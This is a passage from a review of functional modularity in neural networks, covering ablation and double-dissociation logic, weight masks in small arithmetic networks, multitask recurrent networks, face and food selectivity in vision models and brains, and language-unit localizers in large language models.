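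Bullinaria replies that Plaut's two pathways do contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so the dispute is partly about whether to call them modules. Neither pathway is a functional module, but the lesions did reveal a real difference in what the pathways do. Bullinaria also warns that small networks produce misleading dissociations because a single unit can dominate an output. In simulations with Chater, apparent double dissociations became single ones as the networks grew and spread the processing over more units.

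Another defence uses a stricter test. Suppose mild damage to a single system leaves scores of 90% on task A and 60% on task B, and severe damage leaves 10% and 30%. The mildly damaged patient does better on A than on B, and the severely damaged patient does better on B than on A, but damage to one system explains both patterns. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, therefore stresses that each patient must outperform the other on one task. Different amounts of damage to one system cannot produce this crossover if more damage never improves performance. CAV and PW pass the test. Malharin and colleagues did not require their simulated patients to pass it, so their result is weaker than it first appears.

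Davies argues that double dissociation was meant to shift support between theories, never to prove one, and that further cases can shift that support more. If opposite deficits arise by chance from damage to one system, repeated damage in one place should produce both. If they come from damage to separate parts, the location of the damage should predict the deficit. Researchers can repeat a lesion hundreds of times in an artificial network, whereas neuropsychologists often depend on a few rare patients such as DY and CK.

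Repeating a result rules out chance but not every alternative explanation. Davies repeats an example from the psychologist Tim Shallice, in which two people have blind spots in different parts of their visual field. Each can see where the other cannot, and the location of the damage predicts where each is blind, but the damaged areas belong to one continuous map. The transistor lesions were also perfectly repeatable. Converging dissociations are much stronger evidence if they also span many different tasks, because a part that performs a general operation should eventually prove necessary for another task.

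### Controls for a convincing claim

- **Random groups of equal size.** Removing X should harm A more than removing random groups from the same layers, the comparison that Hod and colleagues made for their clusters. Matching the groups for usual activity as well would help to rule out spoofing.
- **Arbitrary tasks.** Researchers should apply the same method to a task or set of categories with no natural unity, as some studies of face networks have done. If it finds an equally dedicated part, the result for faces or language says little about faces or language in particular.
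- **Held-out data.** Researchers should choose X with one set of examples and measure the damage with another, as they do with localizers in the brain. Localizers in language models need the same precaution.
- **Tests in both directions.** Researchers should look for a double dissociation with the crossover that Davies describes. To claim that X is sufficient for A, researchers must also show that A survives when they ablate everything else.

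## Task-dedicated weights and units in small networks

A well-organised system would use different parts for different operations (specialisation) and the same part each time an operation recurs (reuse). To compute a × b and (c + d) × e, for example, a system with both properties would need only one adder and one multiplier. A system with specialisation but no reuse might have a separate multiplier for each expression.

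Reuse makes training more efficient, because a single multiplier learns from every example of multiplication, while a second one has to learn multiplication from scratch. It also complicates the search for functional modules. A multiplier used in both expressions is a module for multiplication but not for either expression, just as a transistor used in three games is not a module for any of them.

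### Learning a mask over frozen weights

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested for both properties. They searched for groups of weights and not groups of units, because two tasks can share a unit but use different connections to it. Their method has five steps:

1. Train the network on everything, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight wᵢ an adjustable number lᵢ, which sets the probability of keeping that weight to 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)). All the probabilities start at 0.9.
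3. Run the network on examples of one task only. Each time, draw a value bᵢ for every weight, which is 1 with the weight's probability and 0 otherwise, and use wᵢbᵢ in place of wᵢ.
4. Adjust the lᵢ values to reduce the network's errors plus a penalty, α(l₁ + l₂ + …), that makes keeping weights costly.
5. Keep every weight whose probability ends above ½ and set the rest to zero.

The resulting mask keeps or removes each weight but cannot rescale it, so it is less able to turn the network into a different one. To choose α, the researchers trained a mask on all the tasks together and raised the penalty until accuracy began to fall, then lowered it slightly.

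A mask for addition shows which weights are enough for addition. Inverting it removes those weights and restores all the others. If addition then fails and multiplication still works, the removed weights were necessary for addition but not for multiplication. If both fail, multiplication probably needed some of them too. The test is strict because even partial overlap can make multiplication fail. For example, if addition uses weights 1 to 6 of a ten-weight network and multiplication uses weights 5 to 10, inverting the addition mask leaves multiplication with only four of its six weights, so it may fail.

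Masking can also create abilities that the network did not have, since earlier work obtained useful performance just by masking an untrained network. Csordás and colleagues checked for this by masking roughly half of a trained network and leaving the other half intact. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case, so the masked half still produced outputs that the intact half could use.

### Two operations, and one operation twice

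In one experiment, networks had to add or multiply two two-digit numbers and give the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input selected the operation. In the other experiment, networks had to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, each with its own inputs and outputs, although one adder would have been enough for both.

Csordás and colleagues trained feedforward networks (MLPs) and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what they store. In the double-addition experiment, the feedforward network received one pair of numbers at a time, because it could not otherwise have sent both pairs through the same weights. Every intact network had almost perfect accuracy. The table shows accuracy on each of the two tasks after mask inversion.

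| Tasks | Network | Without the first task's weights | Without the second task's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, multiplication | Feedforward | 13% and 69% | 20% and 17% |
| Addition, multiplication | LSTM | 2% and 6% | 1% and 2% |
| a + b, c + d | Feedforward | 20% and 94% | 92% and 21% |
| a + b, c + d | LSTM | 2% and 100% | 99% and 2% |

For addition and multiplication, the evidence of specialisation comes mainly from the masks before inversion. With either mask applied, the network could still perform that mask's operation but scored 3% or less on the other. The hidden layers also shared fewer weights between the two operations than the input and output layers did. A feedforward network left with only its addition weights usually added when instructed to multiply. But the inverted masks did not produce a double dissociation, and in the LSTM every removal ruined both operations.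 Csordás and colleagues accept that the separation was limited.

By contrast, ablation separated the two sums almost perfectly, although they are the same operation. Ablation alone would suggest that the LSTM had two distinct modules, but both performed addition. This resembles the case of the two people with blind spots in different parts of the visual field, whose injuries affect different regions of one map.

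Some of this separation was unavoidable because each sum had its own input and output connections. When Csordás and colleagues inverted the masks only in the hidden layers, the LSTM without the first sum's weights scored 16% on that sum and 97% on the other. The feedforward network scored 7% and 62%. But when every input and output connection was restored, both feedforward and recurrent networks could still score around 90% on both sums without one sum's hidden weights. The hidden layers apparently contained spare pathways, much like the backups in language models, but the researchers could not explain why these pathways worked only when those connections were restored.

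### Why a network might learn the same thing twice

Csordás and colleagues suggest that moving data around is hard for an ordinary network to learn. To reuse its adder for a + b on c + d, the network would have to bring c and d to where a and b normally arrive, in the same format, and then send the answer to different outputs. It can move data only through its weights, which change the data unless they have a special structure, so learning a second adder may be easier.

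This explanation is only a suggestion, but the researchers checked that their method can detect sharing. After training, they copied the input and output weights of one sum to the other, so the hidden layers received both pairs in the same form. The two masks then shared almost all their hidden weights.

A test with handwritten digits also found little reuse. The network learned a series of tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. Only the first layer had to change, since it could undo the shuffle and pass the image on to the existing later layers. Even so, the network shared few weights between tasks until it ran out of unused ones. Sharing in the later layers rose significantly when the researchers started each new mask with a strong bias towards weights already in use, which shows that reuse was possible but training did not favour it.

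Attention does not obviously remove the difficulty. A transformer could use one multiplier for both products in a × b + c × d, because a layer can process several positions in parallel. In a × b × c, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer, which has its own weights.

Csordás and colleagues also studied commands such as "jump twice", which a network had to translate into a sequence of actions. They trained the network on all the commands, then trained a mask on a subset in which "jump" appeared only by itself. With the mask applied, the network did badly on combinations that included "jump", and the mask had removed nearly half of the final weights that produce the jump action. They concluded that the network had learned separate patterns for particular combinations. But the penalty on keeping weights favors the smallest set that can handle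 the subset, so the mask may have discarded a general rule because a narrower shortcut was enough.

In networks trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, some weights were needed for only one class. Removing them lowered accuracy on that class by 40 to 60% in a small convolutional network and by almost 100% in a deeper one, with little effect on the other classes. Hod and colleagues had found no such class preference in groups based on connection strength, so weights can be specific to a class without forming a structural cluster. The result held for all ten classes, including trucks and aeroplanes, so dedicated weights are not evidence that a category is special.

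### One recurrent network with twenty tasks

Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues (2019) looked for specialised units in recurrent networks that had learned 20 tasks, most of them based on animal experiments. The networks received one or two stimuli, each with a direction, and had to respond in a particular direction. Some tasks required a response towards the stimulus and others a response away from it. Other tasks required choosing the stronger of two stimuli, remembering a stimulus during a delay or deciding whether two stimuli matched. A separate input indicated the current task.

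The researchers used a measure called task variance. For unit i and task A, it is

TVᵢ(A) = average over time of the variance of rᵢ across stimuli,

where rᵢ is the unit's activity without noise. Suppose a unit's activity for four stimuli is 0, 0, 2 and 2 in task A, and 1, 1, 1 and 1 in task B. Its average is 1 in both tasks, but its variance is 1 in task A and 0 in task B, so it carries information about the stimulus only in task A.

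Each unit then had a profile of 20 task variances. In the main example, a network with 256 recurrent units, an algorithm sorted the units into about 15 clusters by how similar their profiles were, not by how strongly they were connected. Ablating one cluster mainly impaired tasks that required a response away from the stimulus. Another cluster was selective both in tasks with two simultaneous stimuli and in tasks with a delay between them, which suggests that the network reused some of its machinery for decisions.

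The network used both specialised and shared units for two of the tasks. In both, every stimulus had a strength in each of two channels, and the network had to compare strengths in one channel and ignore the other. One group of units worked mainly when the first channel mattered, a second group when the second channel mattered, and a third group in both cases. Ablating the first group eliminated performance on the first-channel task but left the other decision tasks intact. Ablating the second group did the same for the second-channel task, a double dissociation. Ablating the third group impaired all the decision tasks. The first two groups inhibited each other and both excited the third, which is consistent with these roles.

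The number of these clusters depended on the activation function. Yang and colleagues tried 256 combinations of settings and analysed the networks that learned every task. More than 80% of networks with ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh, or with tanh cut off at zero, had only two, the lowest number the algorithm allowed. A penalty on large weights made much less difference. However, none of the simple recurrent networks with either tanh function learned all 20 tasks, so the results for those functions come only from gated networks. Saha and colleagues later found separate subspaces in tanh networks that look mixed when examined unit by unit.

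The clusters also depended on how the networks learned. Yang and colleagues trained their main networks on all the tasks in random order, whereas an adult animal usually learns one task after another. When they instead trained networks on the tasks in sequence and protected the weights that mattered for earlier ones, most units took part in both of the channel-comparison tasks. Recordings from the frontal cortex of monkeys performing a similar pair of tasks also showed mostly mixed neurons, so the network with the clearest modules was less brain-like on this comparison.

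### Shared dynamics

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, asked what the clusters do. They treated the network's activity as a point moving through its activity space. Without noise, its movement follows

τ dh/dt = −h + f(Wh + Vu + b),

where h is the activity, u the input, W the recurrent weights, V the input weights, b the biases and τ a time constant. A fixed point is a pattern of activity where the right-hand side is zero, so the network stays there until the input changes. Some fixed points attract nearby activity and others repel it.

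For example, a network can store a direction with a ring of fixed points. The stimulus pushes the network's activity to one point on the ring, where it stays through the delay. Two separate attracting points can similarly store a choice between two categories. Driscoll and colleagues call such a recurring arrangement a dynamical motif.

Researchers tested whether two tasks share a motif by replacing the input that indicates the task with a mixture, (1 − α)u_A + αu_B, and raising α from 0 to 1 in small steps. If the relevant fixed points move smoothly from their positions in task A to those in task B, the tasks use the same motif. If a point vanishes or jumps, the tasks may use different motifs, but a different path between the two inputs might have been smooth.

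In networks trained on 15 tasks, the tasks that required remembering a direction used the same ring, and two tasks that required remembering a category used the same pair of attracting points. Other pairs of tasks shared no motif during the stimulus. Sharing also appeared in noise-free networks almost ten times larger, so it was not a way of coping with limited space.

The motifs explain why ablating a cluster affected only some tasks. One cluster was active during delayed responses. Without it, the network still responded normally to the stimulus, but the ring could no longer rotate into the directions that drive the output, so performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. Driscoll and colleagues found similar clusters in tanh networks, but these did not correspond to individual units.

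They also tested reuse more directly by training networks on two tasks, one that required a response away from the stimulus and one that required memory. They then froze the recurrent weights and introduced a task that combined both demands, training only the weights from the new task's cue. The networks learned it about as quickly and as well as networks that had practised all 14 other tasks. Networks without experience of responding away from the stimulus learned much more slowly or failed.

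There is some evidence of similar reuse in brains. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained monkeys to switch between three related tasks and found that the same subspaces of neural activity carried the relevant information in more than one task.

### When networks reuse their parts

The results from Driscoll and colleagues and from Csordás and colleagues both fit the claim that networks can reuse an operation across tasks that share outputs, but may learn it twice when both the inputs and the outputs are separate. Driscoll and colleagues' tasks all used the same outputs, and two tasks that relied on different input channels still shared a memory ring, so the claim that networks do not reuse their parts is too broad. In Csordás and colleagues' double-addition experiment, each sum had its own inputs and outputs, so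 a shared adder would have had to send its answers to two different sets of outputs. Recurrence alone cannot explain the difference between the studies, because an LSTM that received the two pairs of numbers one after the other still learned two adders.

Later work with a larger transformer is consistent with this. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a model with about 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols in ten ways, then learned masks over its activity to find the circuit for each operation. The circuits for repeating a string, repeating its last symbol and swapping its first and last symbols also worked well for plain copying, which all three involve. Circuits for related operations overlapped, and combining some of them produced circuits that performed further operations. All ten operations used the same input and output channels, so reusing circuits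 required little routing here.

*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) looked for the steps within a single task. Its image networks had to pick the odd one out of four pictures. In three of them, one shape was inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke one of these conditions. The researchers trained one mask to pick out the weights for "inside" and another for "touching", then removed each set of weights in turn. They applied the same method to rules of grammatical agreement in BERT-Small, a small language model.

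Removing the weights for one condition often reduced performance on that condition more than on the other. However, when the rule combined touching with the number of shapes, one image network had compact weights for touching but more diffuse ones for number, and some results were no clearer than those from randomly initialised networks. Pretraining made the separation more consistent in the language model but not in the image networks. Lepori and colleagues point out that the earlier work on commands did not test for a general operation such as "twice". They found such operations in their own experiments, but each network learned only one combined rule, so the experiments do not show that a network uses the same weights for "inside" in a second task.

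The arithmetic networks in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* are the closest comparison to Csordás and colleagues' adders. A training penalty that pushes weights towards zero left each calculation with fewer, more specialised weights, especially in the deepest hidden layer. The experimenters then extracted the weights for addition and for multiplication and reused them to compute a(a + b) without retraining, routing the data between them by hand. They used the addition weights to compute a + b, converted the answer back into the input format, and gave it to the multiplication weights together with a. With stronger penalties, this was at least as accurate as the full network.

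## Networks that separate faces from other objects

Separate weights for two sums, or for trucks and aeroplanes, do not match any known division of the brain. Faces allow a more direct comparison, because the brain has a face-selective area and some patients, such as DY, can no longer recognise faces but still recognise objects. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) hypothesised that the brain separates the two because this is a good way to recognise both. If so, a network trained to recognise both should also separate them, even if nobody designed it to.

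### Two tasks in one network

Dobs and colleagues first trained convolutional networks on one task each. Some learned to tell individual people apart by their faces, and others learned to classify objects. Each kind did poorly on the other's task:

| Training | Accuracy on faces | Accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|
| Faces only | 82.2% | 17.3% |
| Objects only | 29.3% | 74.1% |

The features that are useful for one task are therefore of limited use for the other, which favors keeping them apart in a network that must do both. They are still of some use, however. *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024) describes networks that were trained on objects and then had only their last layer retrained to identify 1,000 people. These networks processed images in some of the ways people do. For example, turning a picture upside down disrupted their processing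 of faces in particular, and they were sensitive to face-like arrangements in pictures of objects. This is compatible with the table, since a network can make the same kinds of mistake as people without being as accurate as a network trained on faces from the start.

In the main experiment, Dobs and colleagues trained a single network on both face and object recognition, and it did well on both. The network had no separate routes for faces and objects, so it could have used the same filters (the channels of a convolutional network) for everything. To test this, they ranked the filters in each layer by their importance for each task. They then ablated the top 20% for faces and, separately, the top 20% for objects, measuring performance on both tasks each time. Each ablation mainly impaired the task for which those filters ranked highest, a pattern called a double dissociation.

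A segregation index summarises how separate the tasks are in a given layer:

S = (D_own − D_other) / (D_own + D_other)

D_own is the share of performance a task loses when the experimenters remove its own most important filters, and D_other is the share it loses when they remove the other task's. Both are averaged over the two tasks. S is 0 if the two ablations do equal harm and 1 if only removing a task's own filters harms it. For example, losses of 70% and 10% give S = (70 − 10)/(70 + 10) = 0.75.

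The index was low in the early layers, where the two tasks largely depended on the same filters, and rose with depth to 0.75. At 0.75, removing a task's own filters reduced its performance about seven times as much as removing the other task's filters. The index covers only the most important fifth of the filters, so the rest could still serve both tasks.

Dobs and colleagues also applied their procedure to an arbitrary pair of tasks, to test whether any two tasks would produce a high index. The index was only 0.01. Having two tasks is therefore not enough to divide a network, so something about faces and objects must be responsible. The control does not show what that is, because recognising people differs from classifying objects both in the images involved and in how fine the distinctions are.

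Dobs and colleagues stress that the units in their network have no location, which limits the comparison with the brain. The experiment can suggest why the brain would process faces and objects with different neurons, but not why the face neurons would cluster in one place, or why that place is the fusiform gyrus.

### The trouble with food

Dobs and colleagues also trained networks on objects together with food, and on objects together with cars. The last column of the table gives the ratio of D_own to D_other, calculated from each index S as (1 + S)/(1 − S).

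| Tasks | Segregation index | Harm from losing own filters, relative to the other task's |
|---|---|---|
| Faces and objects | 0.75 | 7 times |
| Food and objects | 0.80 | 9 times |
| Cars and objects | 0.56 | about 3.5 times |
| Two arbitrary tasks | 0.01 | about equal |

If separation in a network explains why the brain has a face area, the result for food implies that the brain should have a food area too, but in 2022 nobody had established that the visual cortex had one. Paul Downing and Kanwisher had looked for a preference for food in 1999 and rejected the idea because pictures of food textures produced no stronger response than similar textures of other things.

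Later in 2022, Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher reported such a preference in *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*. They used fMRI data from eight people who each viewed thousands of photographs of everyday scenes. They arranged the responses in a table D, with a row for each image and a column for each voxel, and approximated it as a product of two smaller tables, D ≈ RV. R lists how strongly each of a few hidden components responds to each image, V lists how much each component contributes to each voxel, and no entry may be negative. Unlike a localizer, which starts from a category, the algorithm used no information about what the images showed or where the voxels were.

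This yielded about 20 components per person, five of which were consistent across people. Four of the five responded to scenes, faces, text and bodies, categories for which researchers already knew of selective regions. The fifth responded to food, and its response still correlated with how prominent food was in an image (0.58) after the researchers accounted for colour, curvature and texture.

The method can also explain why earlier studies missed selectivity for food. If a voxel contains equal numbers of neurons that respond only to food and neurons that respond only to another type of image, it responds equally to both and seems to have no preference. The factorisation can still separate the two kinds of neuron if their proportions vary between voxels. In the real data, the food component was clearly more selective than the voxels to which it contributed most, whereas the face component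 was about as selective as its voxels.

Khosla and colleagues wrote that their discovery resolved the conflict between the network and the brain. The timing supports them, since the network results had pointed to food before they reported the component. But Kanwisher co-authored both papers, so the confirmation did not come from an independent group, and later studies have cast some doubt on whether the response is to food as such.

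One complication is that the stronger response to food depends on its surroundings. Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024), in *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex*, tested six new people and again found a stronger response to food in photographs of scenes, even in greyscale. The difference was smaller for pictures of tabletops and similar surfaces, and there was no significant difference when food and other objects appeared alone on a white background. By contrast, the face area does not depend on scenery in the standard localizers, which often show isolated faces.

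The response may also partly reflect what people do with food. *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* (Ritchie, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) compared tools with foods that people pick up by hand. In one area at the side of the visual cortex, about 43% of the tissue that preferred either tools or food to animals preferred both. *Object dimensions underlying food selectivity in visual cortex* (Cortinovis, Orlandi and colleagues, 2025) found two food-selective clusters. One partly overlapped with areas for tools and other objects that people handle. Visual clutter and, to a lesser extent, colour contributed to the other cluster's response.

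Recordings from monkeys provide more support for a food system. Bao and Gong (2025), in *Food-Specific Areas in Primate Inferotemporal Cortex*, located three food-selective regions in macaques and found that the middle one contained many neurons that preferred food. Some of these neurons responded more to realistic photographs of food and others to food cut from its background, and the two types lay at different depths in the cortex. If human cortex has a similar arrangement, fMRI could easily miss one of the types.

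Food is therefore no longer clear evidence against the hypothesis, but it supports the hypothesis less strongly than faces do. The evidence from brains comes from recordings, which show selectivity, while the evidence from the network comes from ablation. A true match would require a patient who could not recognize food but could still recognize other objects, or a stimulation experiment that produced the same result.

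Cars remain a problem for the hypothesis. Khosla and colleagues repeated their analysis with equal numbers of images from nine categories, including trucks, motorcycles and aeroplanes, and found highly selective components only for faces and food. A supporter could reply that the network had trained specifically on cars, which most people never do. Some studies report that the fusiform face area can become selective for cars or birds through experience. But the explanation would then be how much practice a system has had with a category, rather than the category itself.

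### Training without labels

Researchers trained all these networks on images labeled by person or by kind of object. Infants are unlikely to learn to see this way, and the labels could have created the division between faces and other objects that the experimenters later found. Prince and colleagues removed this possibility by using self-supervised training, which uses no labels.

AlexNet was trained on the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet with a method called Barlow Twins. The network receives two distorted versions of each photograph and learns to give them similar outputs, while keeping the numbers in its output as independent as possible. As a result, it learns to tell every photograph from every other. The training includes no labels for faces or any other category.

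Prince and colleagues then ran a localizer on the trained network, using the same images that researchers had used to find selective areas in people. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other categories (bodies, scenes, objects, words and scrambled pictures). They identified units selective for bodies, scenes and words in the same way. In one late layer, 35.7% of the units were selective for one of these four categories. Most of them kept their preferences with a second set of images, which were in colour and included a much wider range of objects.

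To find out whether the network needed these units, the researchers added a layer that used the network's output to sort images into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The right category was among the network's five best guesses 61.5% of the time. They then set all the face-selective units to zero, recorded the change in this accuracy for each category, and did the same for the other three groups of units. The four lists of changes were nearly unrelated, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.02. The lists for faces and scenes were slightly negatively correlated (−0.21).

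The ten categories that depended most on the face units lost an average of 53.2 percentage points when those units were removed, but gained 2.4 points when the scene units were removed instead. The researchers chose the categories using one set of images and measured these losses on another. Removing random groups of units of the same size produced no meaningful differences between categories, so the side effects of setting units to zero are unlikely to explain the pattern.

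ImageNet has no "face" category, so the experiment could not test whether removing face units impairs face recognition. The categories most affected by removing these units were mostly dog breeds, along with things often photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles. Removing the word units affected padlocks and book jackets but also insects. The more strongly a category activated a group of units, the more accuracy on that category fell when the units were removed (the correlation between activity and change in accuracy averaged −0.57). A group of units that a network needs for dogs as well as people is a functional module for some range of images, but "face module" describes it poorly.

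Prince and colleagues also did not test whether the network could tell one person from another, which Dobs and colleagues' object-trained networks had failed to do. They expect that training without labels would be enough if the images included many different faces, but treat this as an open question.

### Between modules and distributed codes

Prince and colleagues use these results to argue for a position between dedicated modules and the distributed code that Haxby and colleagues proposed. They separate the question of how a system's features arise from the question of which of them it uses to recognise a given thing. The older debate often treated these as one question.

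On the first question, they side with the distributed account. The units of a layer learn together to distinguish all the training images, so what one unit responds to depends on those images and on what the other units respond to. Face units are the part of this shared space that points towards faces, not a separate mechanism with its own kind of feature. This explains why a decoder can recover information about every category from almost any part of the space.

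On the second question, Prince and colleagues favour modules. They penalised the weights of the added layer that named the categories, and 85.4% of those weights ended up close to zero, compared with 5.4% without the penalty. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Recognising a category therefore required only a small subset of the units, even though many others carried information about it.

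The argument counters the common inference that recognition must draw on the entire population because there cannot be a neuron for every possible object. It does not establish that the brain reads out its own activity this sparingly, since the experimenters imposed the penalty. The selective deficits are less open to this objection because they also appeared with an ordinary readout without the penalty.

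A comparison with the brain also gives the shared space some support. Prince and colleagues used the network's face units to predict the average response of the fusiform face area to 515 photographs. The predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.58, compared with 0.32 for predictions from a network trained only to identify people, even though the latter could use whole layers of that network. The face area apparently responds to everyday scenes more like part of a general visual system than like a system specialized for identifying people. But the photographs were not chosen to test differences between individual faces, where a specialized network might predict responses better.

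### How closely the selective units resemble brain areas

A network unit can prefer faces for very different reasons than a face-selective brain area does. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, therefore tested for many known peculiarities of two areas, the fusiform face area and the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes. They scanned 32 people and ran eight self-supervised networks on the same 40 kinds of image.

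Units counted as selective only if they kept their preference on two further sets of images. Units that seemed selective in the earlier layers failed this test. In the last layer examined, 3.6% of units were selective for faces and 3.2% for scenes. The 35.7% in Prince and colleagues' study combines four categories and comes from a different type of network.

Across the 40 kinds of image, the average responses of the face units correlated at 0.73 with those of the face area, and the scene units correlated at 0.93 with the scene area. Units and brain areas both respond strongly to their own category, which raises the correlations. When Janini and Cichy left that category out, the correlations fell to 0.59 and 0.83, which means that much of the agreement was in the weaker responses to other things. For example, both the face area and the face units responded more strongly to curved objects than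 to angular ones, and more strongly to animals than to inanimate objects. Both still responded more strongly to animals when the researchers distorted the pictures until nobody could recognise what they showed.

The networks also differed from the brain. The face area responded more to cartoon faces and to isolated eyes than to ordinary objects. Only one of the eight networks responded more to cartoon faces than to objects, while four showed the reverse. Four networks responded more to eyes than to objects, and three showed the reverse. The networks were also more sensitive to picture size. The scene area responded more to an empty room than to a collection of furniture, but four networks responded more to the furniture, perhaps because only about 0.2% of a sample of ImageNet pictures showed an empty room.

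Janini and Cichy conclude that general learning is enough to produce humanlike selectivity. That is fair for most of the preferences they tested, but the failures with cartoons and eyes concern the shape of a face, arguably the property that matters most to a face area. They ablated nothing, so their evidence doesn't show whether the selective features are needed to recognise faces. They also note that general learning can produce features with specialised roles, so their conclusion is compatible with the evidence that the face area has a specialised role.

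### Face units before any training

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, reported face-selective units in an untrained network, which suggests that such units can arise without training. They gave AlexNet random weights and compared its responses to faces and to other objects. They found an average of 250 face-selective units among the 43,264 in the last convolutional layer, counting each position in each channel as a separate unit.

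Only 0.6% of the layer's units were face-selective, but that is more than chance would produce. The statistical test had a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, so about 43 units at most should have passed by chance. The face-selective units responded less to scrambled faces than to whole ones, and their average selectivity was comparable to that of face-selective neurons in monkeys. They also responded more to four new sets of faces, including computer-generated ones, than to objects. Baek and colleagues concluded that random connections may be enough to give a visual system a primitive preference for faces before it has seen any.

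Later studies do not support the stronger reading of this result. Prince and colleagues ran their localizer on an untrained AlexNet and found that 14.6% of the units in the late layer passed, compared with 35.7% after training. The untrained units' preferences were about half as strong by the researchers' statistical measure (6.6 against 13.4) and did not carry over to the second set of images. Janini and Cichy found the same in an untrained network of a different design. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* used a much stricter threshold, checked the units on independent images, and found face-, body- and scene-selective units in trained networks but not in untrained ones.

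The studies may disagree because they changed different pictures. Baek and colleagues tested new faces, while the later studies also replaced the objects and other pictures they compared the faces with. A random unit might respond to an arrangement of light and dark that most faces share but the objects in one set happen to lack. It would respond well to new faces, but its apparent preference for faces could vanish if a different set of objects had the same arrangement. The studies also differed in the layers and statistical criteria they used, which could explain the disagreement too.

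Evidence from brains is also mixed. According to Baek and colleagues' review of earlier work, infant monkeys already have some face-selective neurons and people blind from birth have category-selective areas, but monkeys raised without seeing faces do not develop normal face areas. An untrained network could therefore explain at most the selectivity that exists before visual experience. That selectivity would not be unique to faces, because Baek and colleagues found that random weights also produced units selective for several other kinds of object.

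## Language and reasoning in large language models

In the human brain, language and reasoning rely largely on separate networks. A large language model does both by predicting text, and the developers of most models don't assign units to grammar or mathematics. If training still led models to use largely separate units for language and reasoning, the resemblance between neural networks and the brain would extend well beyond how they process faces and objects.

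Researchers have searched for this division in two main ways. Some use localizers, a technique borrowed from brain imaging, to find units that respond more to one kind of text than to another. Others use attribution patching, which estimates how much each unit contributes to a correct answer. The two methods give different results partly because a unit that responds selectively to one kind of text isn't necessarily needed for a correct answer.

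### Language units found with a localizer

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave 18 language models 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, the same contrast that locates the language network in people. They recorded the residual stream after every transformer block and treated each number in it as a unit. Llama-3-8B, for example, has 32 blocks with 4,096 numbers each, or 131,072 units. For every unit they calculated

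t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240),

where m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average activity for sentences and for non-words, and s₁² and s₂² are the variances around those averages. A high t means that the unit responds more to sentences and does so consistently. The 1% of units with the highest values became the model's "language units".

In ten models, the researchers set the language units to zero. Given the words "The quick brown fox", an intact Mistral-7B continues with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its language units, it mostly repeated the word "fool", but it still completed the phrase after losing the same number of randomly chosen units. Zeroing the language units clearly lowered scores on three sets of language tests, even when they made up only 0.125% of a model's units, while zeroing random sets of that size made very little difference. The language units also responded to new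 material much as the brain's language network does. Their activity was highest for sentences and lower for scrambled words, nonsense sentences with real grammar, arithmetic, and computer code.

Hanna and colleagues object to both the localizer and the zeroing of units in this experiment. Zeroing units can do harm unrelated to their function, and the localizer might make this worse because it searches for large differences in activity. Some units in language models have activity up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and the localizer could easily select them. Even storing these units' values imprecisely ruins a model's performance, so removing them would severely damage performance whether or not they had anything to do with language.

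The objection to the search is weaker than the objection to zeroing. Multiplying a unit's activity by 20 multiplies both the numerator and denominator of t by 20, so large values alone do not produce a high score. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) checked a similar localizer by running it separately on two halves of a set of grammatical sentences with random labels, so that there was no real contrast to find. If outliers dominated the results, both runs would have selected the same units, but the two sets shared only 1.03% of their units, almost exactly what chance predicts. The objection to zeroing still stands because AlKhamissi and colleagues did not match their random units to the language units for usual activity. A few outliers among the language units could therefore account for some of the damage.

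A more basic limitation is that the experiment does not separate language from other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without its language units cannot understand a question, so it fails every task given in words. People with aphasia, by contrast, can often still do mathematics. If every task depends on a set of units, that set is not a functional module for language, however selective its units are.

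The language units may not work as a single system either. In the brain, every area of the language network responds to both grammar and word meanings. Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran a separate localizer for each of 67 points of English grammar in seven models, each time comparing 1,000 grammatical sentences with ungrammatical versions. The set of units found for each point was stable, with 63% to 95% of its members shared between two halves of the data. Zeroing a set lowered accuracy on new sentences of the same type by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units, although in one model the average loss was below one point.

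Different points of grammar mostly had different units. The main exception was agreement, as in "this dog" but "these dogs". Rules about determiners and nouns shared 69% of their units on average, and rules from different kinds of agreement shared between 15% and 23%. Rules about quantifiers shared only 2% with each other, less than they shared with unrelated rules. No unit in any model belonged to all 67 sets. Kryvosheieva and colleagues argue that language models have no general-purpose units for syntax. This looks unlike the brain, but brain imaging measures voxels that each contain many neurons, and a voxel could respond to every kind of grammar even if each neuron in it responded to only one.

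### Localizers for reasoning and for other minds

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried localizers for two other brain networks. They used hard and easy arithmetic to look for a counterpart of the multiple demand network. For the theory of mind network, they used the usual stories, ten about beliefs and ten about photographs. If the units found with arithmetic functioned like the multiple demand network, removing them should have reduced performance most on the hardest mathematics problems. This happened in only three of ten models. Removing the theory of mind units had a specific effect in four of ten.

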